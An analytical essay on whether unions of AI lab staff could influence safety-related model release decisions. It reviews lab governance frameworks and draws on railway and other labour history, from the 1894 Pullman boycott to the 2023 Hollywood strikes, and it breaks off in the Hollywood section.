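# Would an industry-wide union give AI lab staff leverage over safety-related release decisions?

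## Craft unions, industrial unions and the decision to release a model

A trade union is an organisation of workers who deal with their employer as a group. Most unions bargain over pay, hours and conditions. They usually apply pressure through strikes, which can close a plant without leaving any one worker to risk dismissal alone. In 2026 some staff at companies that build artificial intelligence began to organise, and their demands were mainly about what their employers build and who gets to use it. A few writers then proposed unions as a check on the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hope staff could collectively influence whether and when a lab releases a powerful model to the public.

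A union's strength at AI labs would depend partly on who joins. Unionists have argued about membership since the nineteenth century, and the standard examples come from the American railways. A craft union organises workers in one occupation. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, founded in 1863, enrolled train drivers and left firemen, switchmen and track labourers to form their own unions or go without. An industrial union is open to all workers in one industry, whatever their occupation or employer. Eugene Debs and others founded the American Railway Union in 1893, and it led the Pullman boycott a year later. It admitted both engine drivers and track labourers, but only if they were white.

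At AI labs, both types of union are still mostly ideas. Steinhorn (2026), in *Can “Superintelligence” Researcher Unions Decentralize AI Power?*, considers something close to a craft union, an organisation of the highly specialised researchers the companies depend on to build their products. An industrial union would bring those researchers into one union with software engineers, data-centre technicians, security staff and contract workers who label data, across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

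The current union drive at Google DeepMind in Britain fits neither description, because it probably spans several occupations but is confined to one company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, gives a figure of about 1,000 eligible staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) refers to 1,200 people in the London office. The two unions involved, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, have members at many other employers, but the bargaining unit, the defined group of employees for whom a recognised union negotiates, would include only DeepMind staff.

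So a union can be broad in two ways, and it can have either without the other.

| | Members at one lab | Members at competing labs |
|---|---|---|
| **One occupation** | Researchers at OpenAI only | Researchers at every frontier lab |
| **Many occupations** | All staff at OpenAI only | All staff across the AI industry |

Only the bottom right cell is an industrial union in the full sense. The old railway brotherhoods belong in the top right because drivers on rival lines belonged to the same union, but they lacked cross-occupation action, meaning joint action by workers in different jobs. People who worry about a race between AI labs are usually concerned about a lack of cross-employer action, meaning joint action by workers at competing companies. The phrase "industry-wide union" covers both kinds of action, which makes it easy to apply a lesson about one to the other.

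Staff at different labs also don't need a shared union to act together. Separate unions at three labs could agree to refuse the same work in the same week, and a single large union wouldn't guarantee that its members acted together.

### Who decides on a release

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make a model available and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. It is safety-related when people disagree about the harm the model could do, for instance by helping an intruder break into a hospital's computers.

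OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), under which the company tests each new model against two thresholds. A model reaches High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. Before deployment, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

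The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews those safeguards and can recommend that the company deploy the model, test it further or strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee's remit covers major model releases. When the company reorganised the committee in September 2024, it said that members could delay a launch until their safety concerns were addressed.

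Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising this framework. The revision was prompted by a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and by early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The thresholds were still in use on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model.

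Anthropic and Google DeepMind also keep the decision near the top. Under the 2025 text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Before going ahead, they inform the board and a separate trust that elects some of its directors. Above them are the shareholders, among whom the seven founders now hold a joint voting block of 50.1%, according to Steinhorn. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework applies to models that reach one of the company's "critical capability levels". Such a model goes on general release only after a corporate governance body has approved its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Both companies revise these documents often, so titles and committees may have changed since.

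None of these procedures includes a representative of the workforce, though ordinary staff have some rights to information and to complain. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a channel for anonymous reports of non-compliance. In November 2026 OpenAI also brought in assessors from four outside organisations, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include discussions with employees. These discussions give staff another way to raise concerns, but no vote on whether to release a model.

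Some employees have influence because they design and run the tests everyone else relies on, but they hold those jobs at management's discretion. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, but the company disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, nothing in OpenAI's published procedure would have given the team a say in whether it was disbanded. Staff who would rather speak publicly may face contractual limits. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), DeepMind employees were contesting a clause that bars them for life from disparaging the company, and Google had said it would ease the terms for new hires.

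It is not obvious what counts as release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate precautions, so a lab can use a model for its own research long before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* addresses an even earlier stage. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. A promise to hold back the public launch does very little for staff who fear what a model might do inside the lab.

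### Leverage as a comparison of costs

Staff have leverage over a decision if they can change it by making the option they oppose worse for the decision-maker than the one they want. In his May 2026 essay *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely applies the same idea when he writes that the task is "to make capitulation cost more than resistance". He is writing about AI executives capitulating to outside pressure, chiefly from the Pentagon, but the comparison also applies to release decisions.

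Suppose staff threaten a collective refusal, an agreed withdrawal of some or all work until the lab meets a demand. Let *c* be what it would cost the lab to give in, *L* what it would lose if the refusal went ahead, and *p* the chance, in management's eyes, that staff will really carry it out. A management that looks only at expected cost gives in when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

*L* depends heavily on replaceability, meaning how easily the employer can get the refusers' work done by others, including managers, contractors and AI systems. Besides lost sales, *c* includes the further demands that a company may expect after giving way once.

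Invented figures show why the content of the demand matters so much. A lab expects a new model to earn $2 billion, at $50 million a week for the 40 weeks until its successor takes over. A staff walkout would cost the lab $1 billion, and management puts the chance of one at 30%, so the threat's expected cost is $300 million. If staff ask for a four-week delay, or for extra safeguards that reduce earnings by a tenth, agreeing costs $200 million and the lab should agree. If they ask the lab never to release the model, agreeing costs the full $2 billion, and management should refuse even if it is certain that staff will walk out.

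Real cases don't come with such clean numbers, though the ranking seems likely to hold. A delay is temporary, but it can still hurt the people in charge. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) lists model delays, low morale and a talent exodus as the background to that departure in August. Safeguards let the launch go ahead, and labs already spend heavily on them. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing, and the company responded to Astra's Critical rating by requiring stronger protections for release. Staff who ask for more safeguards are asking management to do more of what it already does. A veto would require management to write off the product. The boundary isn't always sharp, since a delay with no end date, or a safeguard nobody knows how to build, amounts to a veto.

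A formal role does not by itself give people leverage. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to an independent ethics board for any artificial general intelligence the company might build. Lovely writes that the board met in 2015 and never again. Its members had a mandate, but Google apparently faced no consequences for letting it lapse.

### Alexander's proposal

The best-known case for organising lab staff is *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November 2026 by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

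Scarce researchers can make a lab negotiate even when the law doesn't require it to, because the lab can't replace them. Labour law matters most to workers whom an employer could otherwise ignore, because it can require a company to recognise and bargain with their union. In the terms above, *L* is so large that even a modest *p* is enough.

Lovely offers some support, calling the researchers irreplaceable for now and pointing to compensation packages that run to a billion dollars. Pay on that scale is good evidence that labs value particular people very highly, but weaker evidence that they depend on researchers as a group. A lab might keep going with the few stars who decline to join, whose pay would rise with every colleague who walked out. Steinhorn also considers whether management could find someone else to build the model, and answers that these companies want the very best people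 and would not settle for whoever was available. That seems right about a long refusal, but when the model is already trained and the launch is a few weeks away, it is less clear that the lab needs its best researchers at all.

Researchers' scarcity may also be temporary. Lovely expects their leverage to disappear once AI systems can do AI research, because companies could then buy chips instead of employing highly paid researchers. In May he thought this would take longer than the talk of 2026 suggested, but he still advised researchers to use their leverage while they had it.

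Any lab whose staff refuse a piece of work can reply that a competitor will do it instead, so the refusal harms the company without making anyone safer. Alexander's other claim, as Steinhorn relates it, is that this argument is much weaker if unions at enough AI companies coordinate their refusals.

Suppose a rival launches during the invented lab's four-week delay and takes a quarter of the lab's earnings from the remaining 36 weeks. That loss of $450 million would raise the cost of giving in from $200 million to $650 million, so a threat worth $300 million would no longer be enough to make the lab agree. If the rival's staff force the same four-week delay, the lab avoids the extra loss and the $300 million threat is enough again. The first lab's staff regain their leverage because their demand costs the lab less, not because they are harder to replace.

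The argument depends on what counts as "enough". A single strong lab outside the agreement, or one in a country where nobody is organising, could bring back most of the $450 million. Lovely, writing before Alexander about military contracts, answers the same objection more loosely. He argues that staff at the rival companies have leverage of their own and may follow an example once somebody sets it. Imitation is easier to start than a joint refusal, but a chief executive has less reason to expect it when choosing a launch date.

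Lovely is also more pessimistic than Alexander about how much AI workers can change. He thinks they can affect whether their bosses sign a Pentagon contract, but he doesn't expect them to turn the companies away from their central aim, which he takes to be automating human work. A frontier release is much closer to that aim than a contract with one customer is. On the cost comparison, this is a reason to expect staff to win delays and safeguards more often than vetoes, with or without coordination.

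If Alexander's two claims are true, they are also true of a union of researchers alone, provided that it spans the labs. They therefore give no particular reason to enrol data-centre technicians or security guards. The usual argument for including those workers comes from the railways, where the craft brotherhoods did not join the American Railway Union's strike in 1894.

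## How the Pullman boycott of 1894 worked and why it failed

Eugene Debs got the idea of one union for all railway workers after the craft brotherhoods lost a strike. On 27 February 1888, engineers and firemen (the men who stoked the engines) walked out on the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad over pay, seniority and grievances. The company hired replacements. Some belonged to the Knights of Labor, a rival organisation open to most trades, and wanted revenge because brotherhood engineers had recently replaced striking Knights on another railroad. Conductors and brakemen, who had their own brotherhoods, mostly kept working. The switchmen, who sorted and coupled cars in the yards, eventually joined the strike, but too late to stop the company from running its trains. The strike had collapsed by the end of the year.

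Debs was then secretary of the firemen's brotherhood and editor of its magazine. Six years later, in his *Testimony to the United States Strike Commission* about the Pullman boycott, he recalled concluding from the Burlington defeat that the brotherhoods were too weak separately and had to unify "the entire service".

Debs's first remedy was a federation in which each brotherhood kept its own members and officers. The engineers and conductors never joined. By Debs's account, the trainmen's brotherhood made a deal with the Chicago and Northwestern in May 1892. The railroad dismissed about 400 switchmen from a rival union, and the trainmen filled their jobs. Debs sided with the switchmen, and the federation broke up. A looser alliance of separate unions had already failed, for much the same reason as the Burlington strike.

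The railroads had learned to take on their workers one group at a time. According to Debs, they cut wages from September 1893 onwards, but no two companies did so at the same moment. Each company started with the track labourers, who had no union, and moved on to the repair shops a few weeks later and then the train crews. By the time one group felt the cut, the group before it had calmed down and, Debs thought, was secretly enjoying the spectacle.

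Debs and others launched the American Railway Union (ARU) in Chicago in June 1893 to end this. According to the United States Strike Commission's *The American Railway Union*, the reasoning was that separate unions breed "petty jealousies" and that railroads can use the unions against each other.

The ARU was less than a year old when it faced its first big test, an April 1894 strike against the Great Northern, a major railroad that had cut wages three times within a year. All classes of employee struck together. *The Pullman Strike of 1894* (Hannon, 2010) recounts that the strike stopped the company's trains for 18 days. The two sides then put the dispute to fourteen businessmen from St Paul and Minneapolis, most of them millionaires, who according to Debs restored practically all of a pay cut worth $146,500 a month.

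### The dispute at Pullman

The Pullman Palace Car Company built luxury railway cars and operated them with its own staff on about three-quarters of the country's railway mileage. Its main factory was in a town just south of Chicago that the company owned, including the houses. When the depression of 1893 reached it, the company laid off much of its workforce and cut the wages of the rest. Hannon puts the average cut at about 25%, while Papke (2008), in *The Debs Case*, puts it at about a third. The company did not lower rents in the town, which were 20 to 25% higher than those nearby.

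George Pullman treated the factory and the town as separate businesses, and he had some grounds for doing so. The company aimed to earn 6% on its housing but was getting 3.82%. It didn't require employees to live there, and nearly a quarter of them lived elsewhere. The commission accepted that the company was within its legal rights. But it found that workers were afraid to move out because they believed tenants were given scarce work first, and that they would lose their jobs if they left. It also thought a slight concession on rent would probably have prevented the strike.

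In early May 1894 a committee of 46 employees asked the company to restore wages to their June 1893 level. The company refused, and a day later it laid off three members of the committee. Management later said a foreman had acted on his own, but nobody told the workers that at the time. Their representatives met through the night and voted 42 to 4 to strike, and about 3,000 people walked out on 11 May. The company sent home the 600 who had stayed and closed the shops until August.

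The strike by itself put little pressure on Pullman. Orders for new cars had already collapsed, so closing the factory probably did the company little harm. Pullman was still earning money from thousands of cars in service across the country, and the people who could stop those cars worked for the railroads.

Many of the Pullman workers had joined the ARU in March. In early May, Debs telegraphed his colleagues to do everything possible to prevent a strike. He thought it was a bad time for one because so many unemployed men were available. The commission later called it a mistake to have admitted factory workers to a railway union, since this drew the union into a fight that wasn't its own. But it conceded that once those members were on strike, a union built on mutual support could hardly abandon them.

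The ARU's convention met in Chicago in June, with delegates representing 465 local unions and about 150,000 members. The union tried twice to open talks. Pullman's vice-president refused to see its first committee and told the second, made up only of Pullman employees, that there was nothing to arbitrate. On 21 June the delegates, most of whom had telegraphed home for instructions, voted unanimously that members would stop handling Pullman cars in five days unless the company agreed to arbitration.

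### How a refusal to couple cars stopped the railways

The ARU asked its members to leave Pullman cars off the trains, not to stop the trains themselves. This would cut Pullman's revenue until the company agreed to arbitrate. Labour lawyers call this tactic a secondary boycott, because it put pressure on each railroad to stop dealing with Pullman, the real target.

Debs predicted to the convention that switchmen would refuse to attach a Pullman car, the railroad would dismiss them, and their workmates would walk out in protest, stopping more trains. The boycott began at noon on 26 June and went almost exactly as he had said.

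The boycott spread and became a walkout because of how the railroads responded. Their body in Chicago, the General Managers' Association, represented 24 railroads and met daily throughout the dispute. According to its confidential minutes, the managers discussed on the first afternoon what to do with men who would not switch Pullman cars but were willing to do all their other work. They agreed to dismiss them.

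At that meeting, most of the managers expected little trouble. The Rock Island thought it had no more than thirty ARU men in its Chicago yards, and the Wabash reported that only a small proportion of its train crews belonged to the union. Four days later, the Wabash's switchmen had stopped work in both Chicago and St Louis, and the Rock Island's switchmen had left the Blue Island yard.

The strike also spread by means other than dismissals. In some cities several railroads shared a switching yard, so a stoppage there also affected companies that carried no Pullman cars. New crews also caused trouble, because engineers often refused to work beside them. On the Michigan Central, which ran no Pullman sleepers, switchmen asked to be excused for a few days from handling freight transferred from other lines. The company refused, and the switchmen announced that they would strike at noon.

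Nobody seems to have counted the strikers properly. Hannon reports 5,000 men on strike after one day, 40,000 a day later, and about 125,000 on 29 railroads within four days. Papke gives only 40,000 for late June. The commission's figures, reprinted in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*, show that about 100,000 employees lost wages on the 24 Chicago railroads alone, but that total may include people who didn't strike and lost work because of the stoppage. Popular accounts often give 250,000 workers in 27 states at the peak. An estimate in the low six figures seems safest for the railways around Chicago. Whichever count is right, the boycott disrupted nearly every line from Chicago to the Pacific.

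### The managers' case and their replacement crews

The managers publicly maintained that the quarrel had nothing to do with them. In a resolution of 25 June, they said that they had no control over Pullman's wages or rents, that none of their own employees had a grievance at stake, and that the boycott was meant to make the travelling public suffer until somebody gave in. They also cited their contracts with Pullman and insisted that a railroad must decide for itself which cars to haul.

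The boycott was largely a sympathy strike, meaning a strike by workers who have no dispute of their own but support others who do. Debs said his members did have grievances, since their employers had been cutting wages for nine months, but he agreed under questioning that there would have been no trouble with the railroads without the Pullman dispute.

His better argument was that the railroads also supported each other in labour disputes. He produced a newspaper report from May 1893, before the ARU existed, describing a pact under which every member railroad would treat a strike on another line as a strike on its own and fire any employee who refused to do the strikers' work. The commission made a similar point in its conclusions, which appear in Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike*. It said that the 24 railroads no longer competed with each other for switchmen and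 were "virtually one" employer.

The association, acting as one employer, was good at finding replacements. Within three days it had hiring offices in eight eastern cities, from Boston to Toledo. It shared out the cost of recruiting and moving the men, and of feeding and paying them until they started work, and initially raised $10,000 from its members. Superintendents and yardmasters coupled cars and drove switching engines themselves.

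Hiring replacements unnerved the strikers as well as helping to keep trains moving. When firemen on one suburban service struck on 29 June, the manager found two substitutes, and the strikers returned to work as soon as they heard. At another Chicago terminal, engineers and firemen refused to work with new men, but they changed their minds a day later, after management prepared to dismiss them.

Debs and the managers give accounts of the end of June that are hard to reconcile. Debs told the commission that by then the railroads were "completely defeated", with their resources exhausted and their trains at a standstill. The managers' minutes for 30 June record many passenger trains leaving Chicago on time and the hiring committee filling every request for men. But they also record the Chicago and Alton's freight at a standstill, no freight moving on the Chicago and Eastern Illinois, and the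 lines in southern California still shut. The managers may have wanted to reassure one another, though the minutes were confidential and report plenty of bad news. The railroads were probably in serious trouble but not beaten.

By Hannon's count, the association sent nearly 2,500 strikebreakers to Chicago before the dispute ended, about one for every forty employees who lost wages. So the ARU had largely fixed the weakness that defeated the Burlington strike. The railroads could run selected trains with outsiders and managers, but they needed most of the old workforce back to restore normal service.

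### The mail, the injunction and the army

Some of the trains the managers most wanted to run, or to be seen unable to run, carried the mail. Hannon writes that the railroads attached Pullman cars to mail trains knowing that the crews would refuse to haul those cars. George Howard, the ARU's vice-president, testified that crews offered to run any mail train without its Pullman cars, and that the companies refused. The companies could reply that they were running their normal trains. Debs said they also claimed that their contracts with Pullman obliged them to haul the cars, but never published those contracts.

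The federal government took the railroads' side on what counted as a mail train. Attorney General Richard Olney telegraphed the US attorney in Chicago to see that regular trains carrying mail "in the usual and ordinary way" were not obstructed. The US attorney then told the managers that he wanted the name of anyone who interfered with such a train, even if only by uncoupling a Pullman car. Under this definition, boycotting Pullman cars on any train that carried mail was a federal offence, even if the switchmen were peaceful.

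Olney had been a railroad lawyer, and while in office he still drew more than $10,000 a year from the Burlington railroad, more than his government salary. For the Chicago cases he appointed Edwin Walker, who was also counsel to the General Managers' Association. The association's lawyers had already advised it to leave prosecutions to the federal authorities, saying that federal prosecutions would be faster and more effective than state ones.

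On 2 July two federal judges granted the injunction that Olney wanted. It forbade the ARU's officers and anyone acting with them to interfere in any way with the business of 22 named railroads. It banned threats and violence, and also "persuasion" intended to get employees to refuse any of their duties. A union leader could hardly send a telegram about the boycott without risking jail. Other courts, from Michigan to California, issued similar orders.

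President Grover Cleveland ordered troops to Chicago on 3 July, over the objections of Illinois governor John Altgeld. Nearly 2,000 soldiers arrived, and together with state militia, police and deputies, the forces in the city eventually numbered more than 14,000. Many of the deputies were there to enforce the injunction.

People disputed at the time whether violence justified sending the troops, and they still do. Papke writes that Chicago was not violent when Cleveland acted, and Debs told the commission that the serious trouble came afterwards. But the managers' minutes for the last days of June describe a signalman badly hurt by a crowd at Hammond, Indiana, an engine crew beaten in Colorado, and a replacement fireman attacked in Chicago. The worst rioting, though, seems to have followed the soldiers' arrival. The commission counted 12 people fatally shot in and around Chicago during the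 strike.

Debs seems to have been too hopeful in believing that, with perfect order, the government would have had no pretext to step in and the union would have won. Olney sent his instructions about the mail in the first three days of the boycott, and they depended on whether the trains ran, not on whether anyone got hurt.

A grand jury indicted Debs and three other officers for conspiracy on 10 July, and a week later a judge had them held for breaching the injunction. Federal agents had meanwhile raided the union's headquarters and taken its books and papers, along with Debs's unopened private letters. By his account, a judge ordered them to return his personal papers. The arrests and the raid disrupted communication between the union's headquarters and local strikers. Debs told the commission that company agents had told railway workers at Nickerson, Kansas, that the men at Newton had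 gone back to work. The Nickerson men telegraphed Chicago to ask if it was true, but nobody was there to answer, and they went back too.

Debs concluded that the courts, not the army or the brotherhoods, had "simply and solely" broken the strike. His own testimony suggests that the army mattered more than that. In July the ARU offered to call off the strike if the railroads would take the strikers back, without recognizing the union or granting the Pullman workers anything. Chicago's mayor delivered the offer. He told Debs that John Egan, who was running the railroads' side of the strike, had said the companies were getting along fine without the strikers. When the mayor said he would then withdraw the soldiers, Egan immediately protested that the railroads had to have them. The managers returned the offer without a reply.

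In early August the union let each railroad's members vote on whether to end the strike, and nearly all voted to end it. At Pullman, anyone who wanted a job had to leave the ARU.

### The unions that stayed out and the workers the ARU kept out

The craft brotherhoods had little reason to help. The ARU was taking their members, and their leaders thought it planned to absorb the brotherhoods. When Debs invited the heads of all the railway unions to a conference during the strike, only the firemen's brotherhood sent anyone.

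Some brotherhood men went beyond staying out of the boycott and sided with the railroads. When firemen on the Santa Fe refused to work at Kansas City, delaying three passenger trains, the company asked the chief of the firemen's brotherhood at Topeka for help. He sent three replacements, and the trains left. On another line, engineers offered to do the switching if the switchmen wouldn't. These episodes were small, but they followed the same pattern as the Burlington strike.

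Ordinary members didn't always follow their leaders. According to a report to the managers on 29 June, the ARU claimed 90% of switchmen but only 25% of conductors as members, and engineers were joining very slowly. But on one line from Pittsburgh, all but four or five of the yard engineers and firemen belonged to it. Overall, the ARU's support was much stronger in the yards.

The other possible source of help was the American Federation of Labor (AFL), an alliance of mostly craft unions outside the railways. Its president, Samuel Gompers, came to Chicago in July with the heads of its member unions. Debs told Gompers that, in Gompers's place, he would call out every industry in the country if necessary. The union leaders decided not to join the strike. By Debs's account, they assured him of their sympathy and voted $500 towards his legal defence. The Knights of Labor had earlier offered a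 general strike in Chicago, but according to Hannon, Debs turned it down.

It is hard to say what a wider strike would have achieved. By the time the AFL met, the injunction was in force and the army was in the city, and a stoppage by cigar makers or carpenters would not obviously have removed either. Gompers's caution probably hurt the ARU less than the brotherhoods' hostility did, because the brotherhoods' members could drive trains.

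The ARU had also turned away workers it needed. Its constitution limited membership to employees "born of white parents", and the June convention narrowly voted to keep that rule days before asking for solidarity with Pullman's employees. The company's sleeping-car porters, nearly all of them Black, worked on the cars the union was boycotting but could not join it. The many Black firemen, brakemen and track labourers on southern railroads were also barred. Some Black workers took strikers' jobs, and they had little reason to refuse them because the union had excluded them.

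The damage done by the ARU's exclusion of Black workers is hard to quantify. The railroads recruited many of their replacements from the white unemployed of the eastern cities, so an open union would still have faced strikebreakers. But the exclusion gave the companies a supply of experienced men who had no obligation to the ARU, and it left the union without members among the staff who ran the Pullman service.

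### *In re Debs*

In December 1894 a federal judge sentenced Debs to six months in jail for contempt of court, and other union officers to three. The criminal trial for conspiracy began in January but ended without a verdict after a juror fell ill and the judge dismissed the rest. The government later dropped the charges.

The contempt sentences went to the US Supreme Court, where Debs's lawyers argued that the government was using an injunction to punish an alleged crime without a jury. The justices unanimously rejected that argument in *In re Debs* in May 1895. They held that the Constitution gives the federal government power over interstate commerce and the mails, and that it may clear obstructions to either by force and may also ask a court to forbid them. A court that issues such an order can then jail people who disobey it.

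The lower court had relied partly on the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against combinations in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court based its ruling on broader federal powers, so it did not have to decide whether Congress had meant that law to cover unions. The Federal Judicial Center's *In re Debs* describes the injunction as a favoured weapon against strikes for nearly 40 years, until Congress restricted its use in 1932. Today's rules on secondary boycotts come from later statutes.

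### Power to disrupt and power to win

The boycott was very effective at disrupting rail traffic. Within a week, a year-old union that none of the railroads recognized had stopped much of the traffic west of Chicago. It managed this largely because workers in different occupations acted together. Switchmen alone were fairly easy to replace, and yardmasters were already doing their jobs on the second day. The railroads had a much bigger problem when firemen, signalmen and shop workers left as well.

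The Pullman Company still never agreed to arbitrate. Leverage depends on how the losses from refusing a demand compare with the losses from granting it, and at Pullman those losses fell on different people. The railroads lost about $4.7 million in earnings and another $685,000 in damage and expenses such as hiring deputies. George Pullman, who could have granted arbitration, lost only the revenue from his cars.

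The union hoped that the railroads would pass the pressure on to Pullman by dropping its cars. But besides losing them a few sleeping-car contracts, conceding would have shown that the ARU could decide which cars moved on 24 railroads, two months after it had forced the Great Northern to restore wages. Debs had heard that the managers meant to destroy the union for that reason. He couldn't document it, but Hannon reports that records later released by Clarence Darrow, Debs's lawyer, suggested the same.

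The managers also had the money to wait. The railroads' combined losses of about $5.4 million were roughly 5% of their net earnings over the previous year. That percentage slightly overstates the damage, since part of the loss was gross revenue. The managers pooled their expenses, and the government paid for the army.

The same union, with the same mix of trades, had won a strike against the Great Northern only weeks earlier. The Great Northern was both the company losing money and the one that could restore the wages. It didn't belong to the General Managers' Association and had no claim on the association's funds or recruits. Two strikes are too few to settle much, and the Great Northern's workers were also asking for something cheaper and more familiar. But the range of trades organised clearly doesn't explain the different outcomes, because the union was open to all of them both times.

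The Pullman defeat is weak evidence against a union of many occupations across AI labs, and somewhat stronger evidence against striking at one company to change another's decision. Staff who refuse to work on their own employer's release are closer to the position of the Great Northern strikers, because the lab harmed by the refusal can itself agree to a delay.

Debs drew a bleaker conclusion. He told the commission that even if every railway worker in the country belonged to one brotherhood and acted together, "it would be impossible for them to succeed". He said a small strike inconveniences nobody and fades away, while one large enough to win hurts the public, and then the courts step in. He had an interest in blaming the courts, since otherwise he would have had to blame his union's decision to begin the boycott during a depression and against his own instincts. But his testimony, two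 months after the union's biggest strike, is still strange, because he had founded it to cure the division that lost the Burlington strike.

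## Strikes that test the Pullman lesson

In 1916, four of the old railway craft brotherhoods won the eight-hour day without stopping a train. Twenty-two years earlier, Debs had told the commission that even a united railway workforce would lose. People often take Pullman to show that refusing work constrains an employer only when several trades do it together. This could mean that joint action is necessary, in which case no trade should ever win by itself, or that it is sufficient, in which case trades that act together should win. The ARU's defeat already counts against the second reading.

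### The brotherhoods' threat in 1916

The engineers, firemen, conductors and trainmen still had four separate unions in 1916, but this time they jointly demanded ten hours' pay for eight hours' work, with time and a half for overtime. The unions' members, about 400,000 in total, voted overwhelmingly for a national strike, and their leaders set it for 4 September.

The railroads offered arbitration but would not concede the eight-hour day. President Woodrow Wilson called both sides to the White House and proposed granting the shorter day and leaving overtime to a commission. The unions accepted and the railroad presidents refused, so Wilson went to Congress. The House passed the Adamson Act on 1 September, the Senate passed it the next day, and Wilson signed it on 3 September. The unions called off the strike. The railroads fought the law in court but gave way the following March, when the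 unions again threatened to walk out. Just afterwards, the Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to four.

The alliance mattered because the crafts were each other's most likely replacements. Engineers usually started out as firemen, so a railroad facing an engineers' strike could promote its firemen. If all four crafts struck, a company would have needed complete crews from elsewhere, and every other major line would have been looking for them too.

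The brotherhoods didn't need the rest of the railway workforce. Track labourers, clerks and repair-shop workers made up most of the industry's employees, but they took no part in the strike threat, and the Act's eight-hour day applied only to people who operated trains. So the 1916 threat is good evidence for joint action by closely related occupations across competing employers, but weak evidence for an industry-wide union.

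Wilson's government also behaved very differently from Cleveland's. An election was two months away, there was a war in Europe, and the country depended on its railways. Wilson asked Congress to ban railway strikes until a public inquiry had reported, but Congress left out the ban and imposed the shorter day on the employers. The threat of disruption had led the government to intervene, as Debs expected, but on the workers' side.

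### The shopmen's strike of 1922

If including more trades made a strike stronger, the railway shopmen should have done better than the brotherhoods. The shopmen, who built and repaired locomotives and cars, included machinists, boilermakers, electricians, carpenters and sheet-metal workers. About 400,000 of them, from seven unions, went on strike on 1 July 1922 after the Railroad Labor Board, a federal panel that ruled on railway wages, approved a pay cut.

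The board had not cut the train crews' pay in that round, and the brotherhoods kept the trains moving. A locomotive can run for weeks with its repairs postponed, so the strike put pressure on the railroads only slowly, and they used the time to hire replacements. Some crews briefly stopped work in August over armed guards and unsafe engines, but their unions never joined the strike.

The board declared that the strikers had given up their seniority, which decided who got the better jobs and who was laid off first. The railroads had promised the replacements that they could keep their places, so the strikers were soon fighting to get back what they had before the walkout as well as to reverse the cut. President Warren Harding tried and failed to broker a settlement. On 1 September his attorney general obtained an injunction from Judge James Wilkerson that was at least as broad as the one against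 Debs, and it effectively ended the national strike. The Baltimore and Ohio and some other lines made separate settlements with their shopmen. Many others kept their replacements and set up unions they controlled.

The brotherhoods' absence surely hurt the shopmen, who also struck after a slump, when replacements were easier to find, and against a government that wanted them to lose. A comparison with 1916 can't show how much each of these contributed to their defeat.

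The coal miners' strike of the same year complicates the comparison further. The miners had an industrial union, the United Mine Workers. About 610,000 of them stopped work for up to five months under the same president, and the union got its previous contract terms renewed, which was all it had hoped for. Roughly 100,000 of the strikers were not union members, and the settlement left many of them out. The strike's breadth helped the union keep its terms, but it didn't guarantee that every striker would benefit.

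### The air traffic controllers in 1981

Members of the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) could claim to be about as hard to replace as any union's members. Training a controller took years, and airlines could not fly a normal schedule without controllers. On 3 August 1981 some 13,000 of them struck for higher pay, a 32-hour week and better retirement terms.

The air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981 were federal employees, and federal law prohibited them from striking. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 and barred them from being rehired. Later that year the government stripped their union, PATCO, of its right to represent controllers.

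The Federal Aviation Administration reduced the work to be done by cutting the schedule, at first to about half the usual flights. It staffed the towers with supervisors, military controllers and the people who had stayed at work. The agency took years to rebuild a full workforce. PATCO had been right that the country couldn't replace its members quickly, but the government could manage for a while with far fewer controllers.

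Pilots kept flying and mechanics kept servicing the planes. Canadian controllers refused to handle American flights for two days, which disrupted traffic across the Atlantic but didn't change Reagan's mind. If the pilots had refused to fly, the supervisors in the towers would have had no planes to direct. Of these strikes, this is probably the clearest case in which support from a second occupation could have made a large difference.

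Even so, a pilots' strike in support of the fired air traffic controllers would have had the same weakness as the Pullman boycott, because the airlines could not rehire the controllers or raise their pay. Reagan had also publicly staked his authority on the dismissals. If the airlines' fleets had been grounded, he might have given way or ordered a harsher response.

PATCO had used a less risky tactic in 1968, when it told its members to keep aircraft exactly as far apart as the rules required. This caused long delays without anyone leaving work. An employer can still punish people for such a slowdown, but firing someone for following safety rules is awkward.

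### Hollywood in 2023

About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike on 2 May 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, with around 160,000 members, followed on 14 July. The actors had their own contract to negotiate, so theirs was not a sympathy strike. Writers and actors both bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the main studios and streaming companies jointly.

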